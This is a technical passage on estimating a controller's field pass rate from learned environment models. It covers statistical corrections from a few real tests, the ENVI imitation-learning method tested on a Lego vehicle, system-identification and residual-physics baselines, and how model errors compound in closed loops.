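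Choosing the top scorer from a large pool is riskier than comparing two versions, because the model may have overestimated the winner's score. When Ariq and Ahmad enlarged the pool from 8 to 32 walker policies, the gap between the chosen policy and the best available one grew from 0.047 to 0.083 on a normalised scale. On a second task, where the model ranked the policies almost perfectly, the gap shrank. The risk therefore depends on how large the model's errors are compared with the differences between the leading candidates.

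### Correlations from four to eight controllers

A published correlation may be based on only a few controllers. A common way to approximate its uncertainty is to convert r to z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), which has a standard error of about 1/√(N − 3), and then convert the ends of the interval back to correlations. For a correlation of 0.9 measured on eight controllers, the 95% interval runs from 0.53 to 0.98. With four controllers it runs from −0.45 to almost 1, so the data would be compatible with a model that tends to rank controllers in reverse order. The approximation is crude for so few points, but a better one is unlikely to change the conclusion that the correlation is very uncertain. Correct rankings of small groups are also weak evidence, because a random order is right one time in 24 for four controllers and one time in six for three.

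These intervals assume that the versions are a random sample of all the controllers the engineer might test. Five settings of one parameter are not such a sample, and they show only how the model handles changes to that parameter. A high correlation across them may not extend to a controller with a new kind of braking logic.

The pass rates behind the correlation are also uncertain. *RoboLab* (2026) reports that with ten trials, the 95% interval around a success rate near 50% extends about 30 points on either side. It recommends at least 100 trials per task to resolve differences of less than 10 points. That is optimistic for success rates near 50%, where the difference between two policies tested independently for 100 trials each has a 95% interval of about ±14 points.

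Noise of this kind usually lowers the correlation. Suppose an engineer runs many versions in a perfect model, their true pass rates are spread evenly over 50, 60, 70 and 80%, and each version has ten field tests. The standard deviation due to chance in each field pass rate is about 15 points, compared with 11 points between the versions' true rates, so the expected correlation is only about 0.6. More simulated runs can't fix this because the noise comes from the field tests. In *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025), scaling up to 200 simulated starting positions narrowed the intervals and made the correlations more stable, but the real success rates still came from the original, smaller set of trials.

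### Correcting many simulated tests with a few real ones

An engineer who can afford some field tests of the new version can use them to correct the simulated pass rate. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, do this with prediction-powered inference, a statistical method for combining many cheap predictions with a few reliable measurements. The engineer runs n tests both in the field and in the model, under the same starting conditions, and then M further tests in the model alone. Let Y_i be the field result of paired test i (1 for a pass, 0 for a failure), f_i its simulated result and f′_j the result of further simulated test j. The corrected estimate is

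R̂ = (1/M) Σ f′_j + (1/n) Σ (Y_i − f_i)

The first term is the simulated pass rate. The second is the model's average error in the paired tests, and this term removes the model's bias, however large.

Suppose an engineer runs 20 paired tests with these results:

| | Field pass | Field failure |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated pass | 15 | 3 |
| Simulated failure | 0 | 2 |

In 20 tests run both in the model and in the field, the controller passes 18 in the model and 15 in the field, so the average of Y_i − f_i is −3/20, or −15 percentage points. It passes 90% of 1,000 further simulated tests, so the corrected estimate of its field pass rate is 90 − 15 = 75%.

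The standard error has two parts. The difference Y_i − f_i is −1 in 15% of the paired tests and 0 in the rest, so its variance is 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.1275. The simulated results have a variance of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Together,

standard error = √(0.1275/20 + 0.09/1000) ≈ 0.080

or 8.0 points. The 20 field tests on their own also give an estimate of 75%, but with a standard error of √(0.75 × 0.25/20), or 9.7 points. It would take about 29 field tests to bring this down to 8.0 points, so the simulated tests have saved the engineer nine.

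The two estimates agree only because the model's pass rate is 90% in both the 20 paired tests and the 1,000 further ones. If it had been 85% in the further tests, the corrected estimate would have been 70%, because the 20 paired tests would have turned out to be slightly easier than usual. The extra tests help only by revealing whether the paired tests were unusually easy or hard, and they can do this only if the same tests are hard in the model and in the real environment.

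If the model's two failures had been unrelated to the field results, the variance of the difference would be about 0.19 + 0.09 = 0.28. The standard error would then be 11.8 points, which is larger than if the model were ignored. A model with exactly the right pass rate can also increase the standard error if it predicts passes for the tests that fail in the field and failures for an equal number that pass.

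Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, avoid this loss with a related method called control variates, which multiplies every simulated result by a coefficient β. If the model is uninformative, the best β is close to 0 and the estimate falls back on the field tests. With the best β, the variance of the estimate is

(1/n) · (1 − ρ² · M/(M + n)) · Var(Y)

where ρ is now the correlation between simulated and field results across individual tests of one controller. It differs from the correlation across controllers in the previous sections, and a model can do well on one and badly on the other. In the worked case ρ is 0.58. As M grows, the variance approaches (1 − ρ²) Var(Y)/n, so even unlimited simulation would make the 20 field tests worth no more than 30. With a correlation of 0.9 they could be worth about 105.

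Badithela and colleagues tested their method on a robot arm that picks up household objects, paired with a physics simulator. With 60 paired tests and a correlation of 0.72, the method saved over 25% of the hardware tests needed for an equally narrow interval. With a second policy and a correlation of 0.59, it saved over 20%. When they dropped the hardest of four starting positions from the second policy's tests, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the method no longer saved any hardware tests, because the simulator could predict little besides the difficulty of that position. A simulator's value therefore depends on the mix of tests as well as on its accuracy.

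They also warn that the control-variate interval can be too narrow when there are few paired tests, because it relies on a variance estimated from those tests, and that estimate may be too low. When they checked this with one simulator in place of the real robot, their results suggested that the interval could miss the true mean more often as they added simulated tests. Their own intervals are valid for any number of tests, but are wider. The worked case needs the same caution, since its correction is based on only three tests in which the field and the model disagreed. Its approximate 95% interval runs from 59% to 91%, which is too wide to show whether the pass rate meets a 75% threshold. The 1,000 simulated tests alone would have given a wrong estimate of 90%, with an interval of only about ±2 points.

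Test results from older versions can also make an estimate more precise. *X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026) trained a predictor on 1,000 test results from each of five earlier versions of a driving policy, adapted it to the sixth version and used its predictions in place of paired simulated results. Closed-loop results from a driving simulator stood in for field results. With 200 tests of the sixth version, the predictor reduced the variance of the estimate by 38.4%, making it about as precise as an estimate from 325 tests without the predictor. Tests of the current version are still necessary, because only they can correct the predictor's bias. The method estimates an average, and the paper leaves rare, severe outcomes to future work.

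Ariq and Ahmad found that the model's errors for two policies were almost uncorrelated even when both started from the same conditions, so a few paired tests may not settle which of two versions is better. Over 500 steps, the average correlation was 0.007 on one task and 0.090 on the other, even though the model ranked the policies well. They explain that different controllers soon lead the system along different paths, where the model makes different errors. The error that the policies share cancels when their average results are compared, but not in individual tests.

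### Certifying a model's accuracy statistically

Statistical model checking methods run random tests until an estimate reaches a required accuracy with a required probability. Esposito and Picchiami (2022) use them in *Formal Certification of Surrogate Models for Cyber-Physical Systems Verification* to certify a fast surrogate for a slow simulator. Their example is a pump that keeps the water in a tank near a set level. They wanted to estimate the average relative deviation from that level to within 2% of the true value, with 98% probability. This took about 60,600 simulations and six hours with the slow simulator alone.

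They first ran 1,000 simulations to fit the surrogate. They then compared its predictions with the simulator's results on new random scenarios until their estimate of its average relative error was accurate enough. This took about 4,470 simulations, and the estimated error was 1.1%. Finally, they estimated the deviation from about 82,000 surrogate predictions, computed in four seconds. The combined error bound was 1.8%, within the required 2%, and the whole procedure took 32 minutes, a saving of about 91%. If the surrogate's own error had exceeded 2%, no number of predictions could have met the requirement, and the method would have rejected the surrogate.

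Any errors in the simulator carry over to the result, as with ARIsTEO's satellite surrogate. An engineer could in principle certify an environment model against field tests in the same way. If this took as many comparisons as it did for the pump, the engineer would need about 4,470 field tests of a single controller version, but Shin and colleagues ran only 50 for each of theirs. The certificate would also not cover the next version.

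## Fitting an environment model to a few logs

Shin and colleagues designed ENVI (short for "environment imitation") for engineers who have only a few logs. They took its training algorithms from imitation learning, in which software learns a task from recordings of an expert, just as a humanoid robot can learn to walk from recordings of a person walking. The recordings pair each state with the action the expert took in it, and the algorithm fits a function from states to actions.

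ENVI treats the real environment as the expert and the field logs as its demonstrations, so the algorithm fits δ instead of the usual π. This works because the environment, like an expert, responds to each input with an output.

### From field logs to a simulated test

ENVI has five stages. In the first, the engineer runs a few field tests of one controller version and divides the logs into a training set and a validation set. Shin and colleagues recommend several tests rather than one, because the model can only imitate variation that the logs contain.

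The second stage is to choose the structure of the model, which is a neural network. Its input is a window of the ten most recent state-action pairs. To produce training examples, the engineer slides this window along each log, one step at a time:

x_j = (s_j, a_j), …, (s_(j+9), a_(j+9))

y_j = s_(j+10)

Here x_j is the input and y_j is the state the model should predict. A five-second log with 20 readings per second contains about 100 pairs, so it gives about 90 examples. A longer window carries more information but slows down training and simulation. Shin and colleagues suggest a window as long as one cycle if the logs contain a repeating pattern.

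The network in their 2024 paper has one convolution layer, which filters noise from the window, and two layers of 512 units each. Together these have about 300,000 weights, or more than 3,000 for every example in a five-second log. Very different weights can fit such a log equally well, so the resulting model depends heavily on which ones the training algorithm finds.

The engineer also decides whether the model's output should be random. A deterministic network returns the next state directly. The alternative is a network that returns a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, from which a sampler draws the next state:

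ŝ_(t+1) ~ N(μ, σ²)

If μ is 12 mm and σ is 1 mm, the next reading will lie between 11 and 13 mm about two times in three. Because the sampler draws a new value at every step, simulated runs with the same start differ, as field tests do, but much of this variation averages out over a run. A low battery, by contrast, affects the vehicle for the whole test, and the model can reproduce that only if the last ten pairs show signs of it.

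In the third stage, the software trains the model and saves a copy after each of 500 passes through the training logs, because later copies are not always better. In the fourth stage, it runs the controller against every copy, starting from the same points as the validation logs, and keeps the copy whose runs match those logs best. The engineer can measure the match by one-step error, Euclidean distance or DTW. In the last stage, the engineer runs the controller against the selected copy as often as the test requires. Each simulated run needs ten recorded pairs to start from, which is half a second of real driving.

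### Behaviour cloning, GAIL and their combination

Behaviour cloning is the simplest of the three training algorithms. The model predicts the next state for every window in the training logs, and an optimiser adjusts the weights to reduce the difference between the predicted and recorded states. Training is fast and easy to implement. But the model trains only on windows from the logs, while in a simulated run the windows fill up with its own slightly wrong predictions. The fewer logs there are, the less likely they are to contain windows similar to those in the simulated run.

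A random output needs a suitable measure of error. Suppose the software draws a prediction from the sampler and squares its difference from the recorded state y. The expected result is

(y − μ)² + σ²

which training can always reduce by shrinking σ. The model then becomes nearly deterministic, however noisy the environment is. Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, found this fault in the released code of a model for a four-legged robot. The usual remedy is to minimise ln σ + (y − μ)²/(2σ²) instead, which becomes large if σ is small compared with the actual errors.

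Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016, trains a second network alongside the model. This network, the discriminator, estimates whether a next state is real or simulated. One round of training in ENVI goes as follows:

1. The model predicts the next state for each recorded window.
2. The discriminator receives the windows with both the recorded and the predicted next states, and the software adjusts it to tell the two apart.
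3. The model receives the first window of a log and predicts the next state.
4. The discriminator scores the prediction, and a more realistic prediction earns a higher reward.
5. The controller under test receives the predicted state and computes its action.
6. The oldest pair leaves the window, the predicted state and the new action enter it, and steps 3 to 5 repeat for the length of the log.
7. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the model to earn more reward.

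In steps 3 to 6 the controller runs in a closed loop with the unfinished model, so the model trains on the kind of windows it will receive in a simulated run. Training also takes into account rewards from later in the run. Shin and colleagues discount these by a factor of 0.99 per step, so a reward 100 steps later still counts for 0.99^100, or about 37%, of its full value. A prediction that leads to unrealistic readings a few seconds later therefore lowers the model's reward, even if it looked plausible at the time. The controller can be any program, including one full of if-statements, because reinforcement learning works by trial and error and needs no derivatives of the controller's code.

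However, the discriminator's real examples still come from the logs. The discriminator can train the model to keep its runs similar to recorded ones, but the logs don't show how the real vehicle responds in other situations. GAIL is also slower than behaviour cloning and may never converge if its settings are poorly chosen.

The third algorithm, BCGAIL, adjusts the model using both error signals. The recorded states provide an exact target for every window in the logs, and the discriminator provides feedback on windows that arise in the model's own runs.

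Shin and colleagues compared the three algorithms in their 2022 paper, using one-second logs from a single version of the lane-keeping controller. The table shows accuracy averaged over their eight measures of driving quality. The random environment's average was 82.47%.

| Training logs | Behaviour cloning | GAIL | BCGAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 97.53% | 96.15% | 98.69% |
| 15 | 97.27% | 97.62% | 99.20% |
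| 30 | 97.49% | 97.83% | 99.30% |

With three logs, GAIL was the least accurate of the three methods, despite its reputation for working well with little data. Behaviour cloning was no more accurate with 30 logs than with three, which suggests that a shortage of data was not its main problem. BCGAIL was more accurate with three logs than either of the other methods was with 30. Its error with three logs was 1.31 points, about half that of behaviour cloning.

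A simpler way to train a model on its own predictions is to run it for a few steps with the recorded actions and compare the resulting states with the recorded ones. This requires neither a discriminator nor a running controller, but the recorded actions do not respond to the model's errors as a controller's would. Singh tested this method on ten 20-second recordings of a walking robot, holding each recording out of training once. Singh trained one set of models on eight-step runs of their own predictions and another on single steps. After 368 steps, or about seven seconds, the error of the models trained on single steps was 5.9 times as large, and they did worse on all ten recordings. On the two recordings that Singh examined more closely, they also did worse than a constant prediction of the average state. They were slightly better at predicting just one step. The robot had only one gait,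 so the size of the gap may not carry over to other machines, but its direction agrees with the advantage of BCGAIL over behaviour cloning.

### The 2024 experiment with a Lego vehicle

For their 2024 paper, Shin and colleagues tested ENVI on three versions each of their Lego vehicle's lane-keeping and cruise controllers. The lane is white on one side and black on the other, so the brightness of the ground indicates the vehicle's position, and the lane-keeping controller sets a turning rate in response. The cruise controller reads the distance to the vehicle ahead and sets a speed to keep a 200 mm gap. A lane-keeping test took about 5 seconds and a cruise test about 10.

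Shin and colleagues ran 50 field tests of each version, 300 in total. They used five-fold cross-validation, dividing each version's 50 logs into five groups of ten and setting aside a different group in each round. They used 20 of the other 40 logs to train the model and 20 to select its best copy. The ten logs set aside provided the field results for comparison. The researchers repeated this for all 18 combinations of three algorithms, two kinds of output and three selection criteria, and rated each combination by the imitation score, which compares the distributions of comfort and safety results.

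They then tested whether each design choice affected the score. The table gives each choice's p-value, which is the probability of seeing differences at least as large as those observed if the choice had no effect.

| Design choice | Lane keeping | Cruise control |
|---|---|---|
| Training algorithm | 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 5.2 × 10⁻¹² |
| Deterministic or random output | 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.47 |
| Selection criterion | 3.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.47 |

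Shin and colleagues conclude that the algorithm matters most, then the kind of output, then the selection criterion. BCGAIL was the best algorithm for both controllers. The ranking of the other two choices is based only on the lane-keeping results, because neither choice had a detectable effect for cruise control. The p-values are probably too small, because the test assumes independent scores, but any two rounds share 30 of their 40 training and validation logs. The algorithm's effect is strong enough that correcting for this is unlikely to change the conclusion about it.

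A choice that makes no difference on average can still matter in combination with another. For cruise control, the three best configurations all used BCGAIL with a random output, and the best scores with a random output were much lower (better) than the best with a deterministic one. One possible explanation is that a discriminator can learn to detect runs with too little noise, which helps keep σ realistic in a way that behaviour cloning may not.

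Shin and colleagues then compared their recommended configuration (BCGAIL, a random output and selection by DTW) with two standard regression methods, polynomial regression and a random forest. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, each fitted to a random sample of the examples. The table shows the mean error in the safety results, which are based on the largest distance from the lane centre and on the distance to the vehicle ahead.

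| Environment model | Lane keeping (mm) | Following distance (mm) |
|---|---|---|
| Random environment | 6.04 | 86.07 |
| Polynomial regression | 2.37 | 28.34 |
| Random forest | 1.66 | 18.77 |
| ENVI | 1.19 | 10.49 |

ENVI's error was 29% lower than the random forest's for lane keeping and 44% lower for following distance. It also had the smallest errors in passenger comfort. Shin and colleagues consider an error of about 10 mm acceptable given the noise of the vehicle's ultrasonic sensor. They did not compare this error with the variation between repeated field tests.

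It is not clear how much of ENVI's advantage comes from imitation learning. The two regression models were deterministic, so their simulated runs hardly varied, while ENVI sampled its output. A random forest with added noise would have been a fairer comparison.

When Shin and colleagues reduced the number of training logs, ENVI with a single log scored about the same on imitation as the regression methods with 20. This is the paper's most attractive result for an engineer who pays for every field test. But an engineer can learn from one log only how readings fluctuate within a run, not how runs differ from each other. Validation logs also come from field tests, so an engineer who trains on one log and uses 20 more to choose among 500 saved copies of the model has run 21 field tests.

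The experiment was also an easy case because each controller sensed a single number, the tests were short, and the machine was a toy. Shin and colleagues point out that imitation learning can handle inputs with 30,000 values, such as small colour images, but they did not try this with ENVI. Their 2022 paper reports that error did not build up in runs ten times as long as their one-second logs, but those runs still lasted only ten seconds. The 2024 experiment also tested each version in a model fitted to logs of that same version, so it provides no evidence about reusing a model to test other versions.

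### Linear models

Control engineers have fitted models to recorded inputs and outputs for decades, under the name of system identification. The simplest kind of model is linear. For the small test vehicle it has just two unknowns:

s_(t+1) = αs_t + βa_t

The engineer chooses α and β to minimise the squared one-step error, which a computer can do exactly in a single calculation. A short log can be enough to fit so few unknowns, provided its actions vary in the right way.

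The old controller's log does not meet this condition. Its steering angle is always minus one eighth of the distance from the centre, so the model's prediction is (α − β/8)s_t, and the log only shows that α − β/8 equals one half. The true values, α = 1 and β = 4, fit perfectly, but so do α = 0.5 and β = 0, which would mean that steering has no effect and the vehicle drifts back to the centre by itself. More logs of the same controller would not help if they followed the same rule exactly. The engineer has to add steering that departs from this rule during the field test, such as small random movements.

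Inputs that vary enough to determine a model are called persistently exciting. Sivaranjani, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Control-Oriented System Identification*, give a condition for how long such a log must be. If a linear system has m inputs and n internal states, one log of N readings is enough to decide whether any run of L steps could have come from the same system, as long as

N ≥ (m + 1)(n + L) − 1

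For a vehicle with one input, two states (position and heading) and runs of 100 steps, the model needs N = 2 × 102 − 1 = 203 readings, or about ten seconds of driving at 20 readings per second. This assumes noise-free readings and an exactly linear system, so a real vehicle needs more.

Some environments are simple enough for a model of this kind. The temperature of a room with steady heating, for example, roughly follows an exponential curve, the response of a linear system with one state. *Data Driven Testing of Cyber Physical Systems* (2021) uses logs to learn models of building environments. It concerns consumer devices, which engineers usually test in only a few simulations.

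Friction, steering limits and other nonlinear effects make a linear model less accurate, but more flexible models do not always do better. *Baseline Results for Selected Nonlinear System Identification Benchmarks* (Champneys, Beintema and colleagues, 2024) compared ten standard methods on five recorded benchmark datasets. Each model had to run on its own predictions, but its inputs came from the recording, not from a controller responding to it. The table shows the typical (root-mean-square) error of five methods on four of the datasets.

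| Model | Electronic oscillator (mV) | Drive with friction (mm) | Water tanks (V) | Coupled electric drives (ticks/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 6.96 | 5.53 | 0.588 | 0.224 |
| Polynomial | 0.640 | 5.17 | 0.413 | 0.10 |
| Gaussian process | 0.301 | 1,690 | 0.622 | 0.102 |
| Feedforward network | 2.80 | 133 | 2.04 | 0.142 |
| Recurrent network | 1.49 | 220 | 0.396 | 0.286 |

The feedforward network predicts the next output from a window of past inputs and outputs, much like an ENVI model trained by behaviour cloning. The network was less accurate than the linear model on three of the five benchmarks. The polynomial model was the most dependable, beating the linear model on all five. It also took very little computing time, so Champneys and colleagues recommend trying it first.

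### Gaussian processes and ensembles

A Gaussian process predicts an outcome from the recorded outcomes of similar inputs, and it also estimates how uncertain the prediction is. A function k(x, x′), called the kernel, defines how similar two inputs are. For recorded inputs with outcomes y, a new input x has the prediction and variance

μ(x) = kᵀ(K + σ_n²I)⁻¹y

v(x) = k(x, x) − kᵀ(K + σ_n²I)⁻¹k

where K contains the similarities between the recorded inputs, k those between x and each recorded input, I is the identity matrix and σ_n² is the variance of the noise.

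Suppose a Gaussian process has to predict how far the small test vehicle moves for a given steering angle. Its only example is that 2° of steering to the left moved the vehicle 8 cm to the left. With the common kernel exp(−(a − a′)²/(2ℓ²)), a length scale ℓ of 4° and no noise, the similarity between 2° and 10° is exp(−2), or 0.135. The predicted movement for 10° is therefore 0.135 × 8, or 1.1 cm, although the vehicle would move 40 cm. The standard deviation is zero at 2°, but at 10° it is 99% of what it was before the process had any data, so the engineer knows not to rely on the prediction there.

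Gaussian processes are well suited to a handful of logs, but their computing time grows with the cube of the number of examples, so twice as many logs take eight times as long. Champneys and colleagues therefore used only the first 1,000 samples of the larger benchmarks. The Gaussian process was the most accurate of their ten methods on the oscillator but by far the least accurate on the drive with friction, where its error was 1,690 mm. They attribute the difficulty of that benchmark to friction and to the very different scales of its inputs and outputs. A kernel like the one above assumes that similar inputs have similar outcomes, and friction violates this when a slightly stronger push sets a stationary machine in motion.

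An ensemble estimates uncertainty with neural networks, which can handle more data. The engineer trains several networks on the same logs, each starting from different random weights. Their predictions tend to be similar where the logs contain many examples and to differ elsewhere, so a wide spread indicates where the model is unreliable.

Singh tested how well the spread of an ensemble's predictions indicates their error, using a published ensemble of five networks that models a walking robot. Over 100 steps, the spread had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the actual error, so it was good at ranking predictions by error. But the spread was far too small. Only 4.6% of errors were smaller than it, compared with the roughly 68% expected if it were an accurate standard deviation. The published code gives every network the average prediction of all five as its next input, which prevents them from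 drifting apart. When Singh let each network continue from its own predictions, the share rose to 33%. The five networks also share most of their layers, so they can make the same mistakes. An engineer could use the spread to decide which simulated runs to repeat in the field, but not as an error bar on a test result.

### Physics models with a learned correction

An engineer who knows part of the physics can fit a model to the remainder:

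s_(t+1) = f(s_t, a_t) + r(s_t, a_t)

Here f is a physics model and r is a learned correction, often called the residual. The engineer computes f for each recorded step, subtracts it from the recorded next state and fits r to the differences. For the Lego vehicle's cruise controller, f could be a one-line formula that changes the gap at each step by 0.05 seconds times the difference between the two vehicles' speeds. The correction would only have to account for effects such as wheel slip and the delay before the motor reaches the commanded speed. Shin and colleagues did not compare ENVI with such a model, which would have been a stronger baseline than a random forest.

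Physics helps most where there are no logs. Suppose the engineer of the small test vehicle believes that each degree of steering moves it 3.5 cm, but the true figure is 4 cm. For 2° to the left, the physics model predicts 7 cm and the logged movement is 8 cm, so the correction is 1 cm. If r is a Gaussian process with the same kernel as before, its correction for 10° is 0.135 cm and the complete model predicts 35.1 cm. That is 4.9 cm short of the true 40 cm, whereas the Gaussian process without physics was almost 39 cm short. Far from the logs, the correction fades to zero, so the complete model predicts the same movement as the physics model.

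Researchers choose the correction to suit the data they have. For robots that push objects, *ActivePusher* (2025) uses a neural network that takes the physics model's output as one of its inputs. *Task-Oriented Active Learning of Residual Dynamics for Model Predictive Path Integral Control* (2026) fits a separate Gaussian process to each part of the correction, which keeps updates fast while the machine is running. *Data-driven Interpretable Hybrid Robot Dynamics* (2025) uses an explicit formula that an engineer can read and check. In simulated tests on a seven-joint robot arm, such formulas were much more accurate than neural networks, including on new data. However, the simulated arm follows known equations, so a formula could in principle be exactly right.

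The water tanks in the benchmark comparison provide the most direct evidence that combining physics with a learned model can beat either alone. Champneys and colleagues cite an earlier model that combines the tanks' physics with a Gaussian process. Its error was 0.191 V, less than half that of the physics alone or of the best of their ten standard methods. *Physics-informed neural networks in the small-data regime* (Katsuba, Rudenko and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar advantage for a different technique, which penalises a network during training if it violates known equations. With 20 or 50 measurements of heat flow or of fluids in porous rock, at least one such network had the best average accuracy in every comparison, ahead of Gaussian processes and other standard methods, though it took much longer to fit. These problems involve no controller, so the result is only indirectly relevant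 to closed-loop tests.

A learned correction is no better than other fitted models at predicting what happens outside its training data. *A guided residual search for nonlinear state-space identification* (2026) starts with a linear model instead of a physics model and corrects it with a neural network. On one test signal from the electronic oscillator, most of the remaining error arose where the signal exceeded the range of the training data.

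A network with no built-in physics has to learn even obvious facts from examples. Zhang, Badakis and colleagues (2025), in *A Vehicle-in-the-Loop Simulator with AI-Powered Digital Twins*, collected 92,077 samples from one-tenth-scale cars to fit a recurrent network that predicts speed. That is about 46 times the number of samples in the 20 training logs of a lane-keeping version. They then added an equal number of all-zero samples so the network would not predict movement for a stationary car with no speed command. The network matched the real car's speed better than a simple physics model. Both models closely matched the real car's path, and the physics model needed only a few measured constants.

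## Why small model errors grow or fade in a closed loop

In a simulated run, each prediction becomes part of the model's next input. If the model predicts a position slightly too far to the right, the controller steers slightly too far to the left, and the model's next prediction starts from a slightly wrong position and steering angle. Researchers call this build-up compounding error. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that long runs can amplify small one-step errors very quickly unless the learned dynamics draw nearby states together. Many control loops do draw them together, because controllers are designed to do so. The same model can therefore be accurate with one controller version and useless with another.

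### The same bias in three loops

Suppose a model of the small test vehicle predicts every position 0.1 cm too far to the right and is otherwise exact. The controller steers back by k degrees for every centimetre of error, and each degree moves the vehicle 4 cm. The real and simulated positions are then

s_(t+1) = (1 − 4k) s_t

ŝ_(t+1) = (1 − 4k) ŝ_t + 0.1

Subtracting the first line from the second gives the gap between the two runs, e_t = ŝ_t − s_t:

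e_(t+1) = λe_t + 0.1, where λ = 1 − 4k

The controller corrects the gap as it would a real deviation. If the gap starts at zero, after n steps it is 0.1 × (1 + λ + λ² + … + λ^(n−1)).

| Loop | Gap after 1 step (cm) | After 10 steps | After 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinks deviations (λ = 0.7) | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| Neutral (λ = 1) | 0.1 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| Enlarges deviations (λ = 1.1) | 0.1 | 1.6 | 116 |

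In the first loop, the gap settles at 0.1/(1 − 0.7), or 0.33 cm. Model error is therefore harder to notice with a stabilising controller than with an unstable one.

The verdict can still be right when the gap is large. If the vehicle in the third loop starts 16 cm from the centre, its deviation from the centre also grows by 10% per step. The real and simulated vehicles both leave the lane at step 12, when the gap between them is only about 2 cm.

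Errors that change λ are more dangerous. Suppose the model has no constant bias but underestimates the effect of steering, at 3.5 cm per degree instead of 4 cm. With the old controller, which steers 0.125° per centimetre, λ is 0.5 on the road and 0.56 in the model, and a simulated run that starts at 16 cm never differs from the real one by more than 1.1 cm. A new version steers 0.52° per centimetre. On the road its λ is −1.08, so the vehicle swings a little wider at every step and leaves the lane at step 15. In the model its λ is −0.82 and the swings shrink to less than 1 cm by step 15, so the new version would pass in simulation despite failing on the road.

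### Loops with more than one state

Real loops have several states, such as position, heading and speed, but similar formulas apply. *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) proves one for runs with a fixed sequence of actions. If the one-step error never exceeds ε, and the environment multiplies the distance between two states by at most L, the gap after k steps is at most

ε × (1 + L + L² + … + L^(k−1))

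Here L describes the environment alone, because no controller responds to the gap. L is 1 for the test vehicle, so the formula allows the gap to grow steadily, even though the old controller would have kept it small.

*React to Surprises* (2025) gives a bound for the whole loop, including the controller, when the loop is contracting, meaning that the distance between any two runs shrinks at a rate α below 1. A disturbance of at most d per step then leaves a lasting gap of at most βd/(1 − α) between the disturbed and undisturbed runs. The constant β allows for runs that move apart before they converge, as when a vehicle with a slightly wrong heading first drifts sideways. With d = 0.1 and α = 0.7, the limit is 0.33 for β = 1, as in the table, and 1 for β = 3. Because the disturbance can vary with the state, an engineer can treat the model's error as one.

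Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022), in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, measured how stability affects error. They fitted neural networks to simulated linear systems with three states and varied the systems' eigenvalue, which corresponds to λ. In stable systems the error soon levelled off. It rose sharply as the eigenvalue approached 1, and beyond 1 it grew too fast to plot. The actions were random and fixed in advance, so the experiment shows the effect of the environment's stability without a controller's corrections. The effect of the actions also changed from run to run, so no model could have learned it. Setting all actions to zero reduced the errors about a hundredfold, but the curves kept a similar shape.

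### When the run leaves the logs

These formulas assume that the one-step error stays below a fixed limit in every state the simulated run visits. An engineer can measure this error only in the states in the logs, and it is usually larger elsewhere.

This can make a stable loop unstable in the model. Suppose λ is 0.7, and the model's bias is 0.1 cm on the recorded path but grows by 0.4 cm for every centimetre that the simulated run strays from it. If the bias always pushes the run further away, the gap follows

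e_(t+1) = 0.7e_t + 0.1 + 0.4e_t = 1.1e_t + 0.1

and reaches 116 cm after 50 steps, even though the real vehicle returns to the centre without trouble.

The effect is easy to see in models that predict video. *Persistent Robot World Models* (Bardhan, Drozdik and colleagues, 2026) shows predictions of a robot arm at work in which a bowl dissolves into a blob within seconds. The model received only real frames as input during training, but in a simulated run it receives its own slightly blurred frames, and the frames it predicts from them are worse. Bardhan and colleagues argue that more training of the same kind would not help, because none of it would include imperfect input.

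### Bounds for one-step and adversarial fitting

*Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (Xu, Li and Yu, 2020) derives limits on the error in a test result for models fitted by behaviour cloning and by GAIL. The test result is a value V, the expected sum of the rewards at each step, discounted by a factor γ per step. For example, the reward could be 1 when the vehicle is inside its lane and 0 otherwise. The discount gives the test an effective horizon of 1/(1 − γ) steps. If γ is 0.99, this is 100 steps, or five seconds at 20 readings per second.

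The bounds rest on the following assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states and actions, and the engineer knows the reward function. No reward is larger than R or smaller than −R.
- One controller, π_D, produced all the logs.
- The tested controller π differs from π_D by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of at most ε_π in every state.
- For one-step fitting, the divergence between the real and predicted distributions of the next state is at most ε_m. This is an average over the states and actions that π_D reaches in the real environment.

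The difference between the real and simulated values of π is then at most

√2 R√ε_m / (1 − γ)² + 2√2 R√ε_π / (1 − γ)²

The first term comes from the model's error and grows with the square of the effective horizon. If the model has a small chance δ of going wrong at each step, the chance of an error by step t is up to about tδ. Once the model has gone wrong, the reward at every later step can be wrong too, so the losses over T steps add up to about δ(1 + 2 + … + T), or δT²/2.

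For adversarial fitting, the bound is

2√2 R√ε_m / (1 − γ) + 2√2 R√ε_π / (1 − γ)²

and the model term grows only linearly with the horizon. However, ε_m has a different meaning here. It limits the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a relative of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, between all the transitions that π_D produces in the model and all those it produces in the real environment. In other words, the theorem starts from simulated runs that already resemble real ones as a whole, while the one-step bound has to work this out from single steps and loses a factor of the horizon in doing so. Xu and colleagues attach a similar caution to their parallel result for imitated controllers, where the advantage of GAIL depends on training that properly achieves its objective.

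Both bounds contain the same term for the difference between the controllers, and Xu and colleagues consider its quadratic growth unavoidable. The term arises because the proof compares π in the real environment with π in the model indirectly. It goes from π to π_D in the real environment, then to π_D in the model, and finally to π in the model. The term therefore remains even if the model is perfect everywhere and the true error is zero.

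This term makes the bound useless for ordinary control code, which is deterministic. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between two deterministic controllers is infinite if they choose different actions in even one state, because each gives its chosen action a probability of 1. An engineer who changes one steering parameter therefore gets no guarantee. The term is finite only for controllers that choose their actions partly at random, as many learned policies do during training.

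### What a worst-case bound still tells an engineer

Even when the tested controller is the one that produced the logs, the one-step bound can be too loose to use. With γ = 0.99, rewards between 0 and 1 and a model error ε_m of 0.0001, it is

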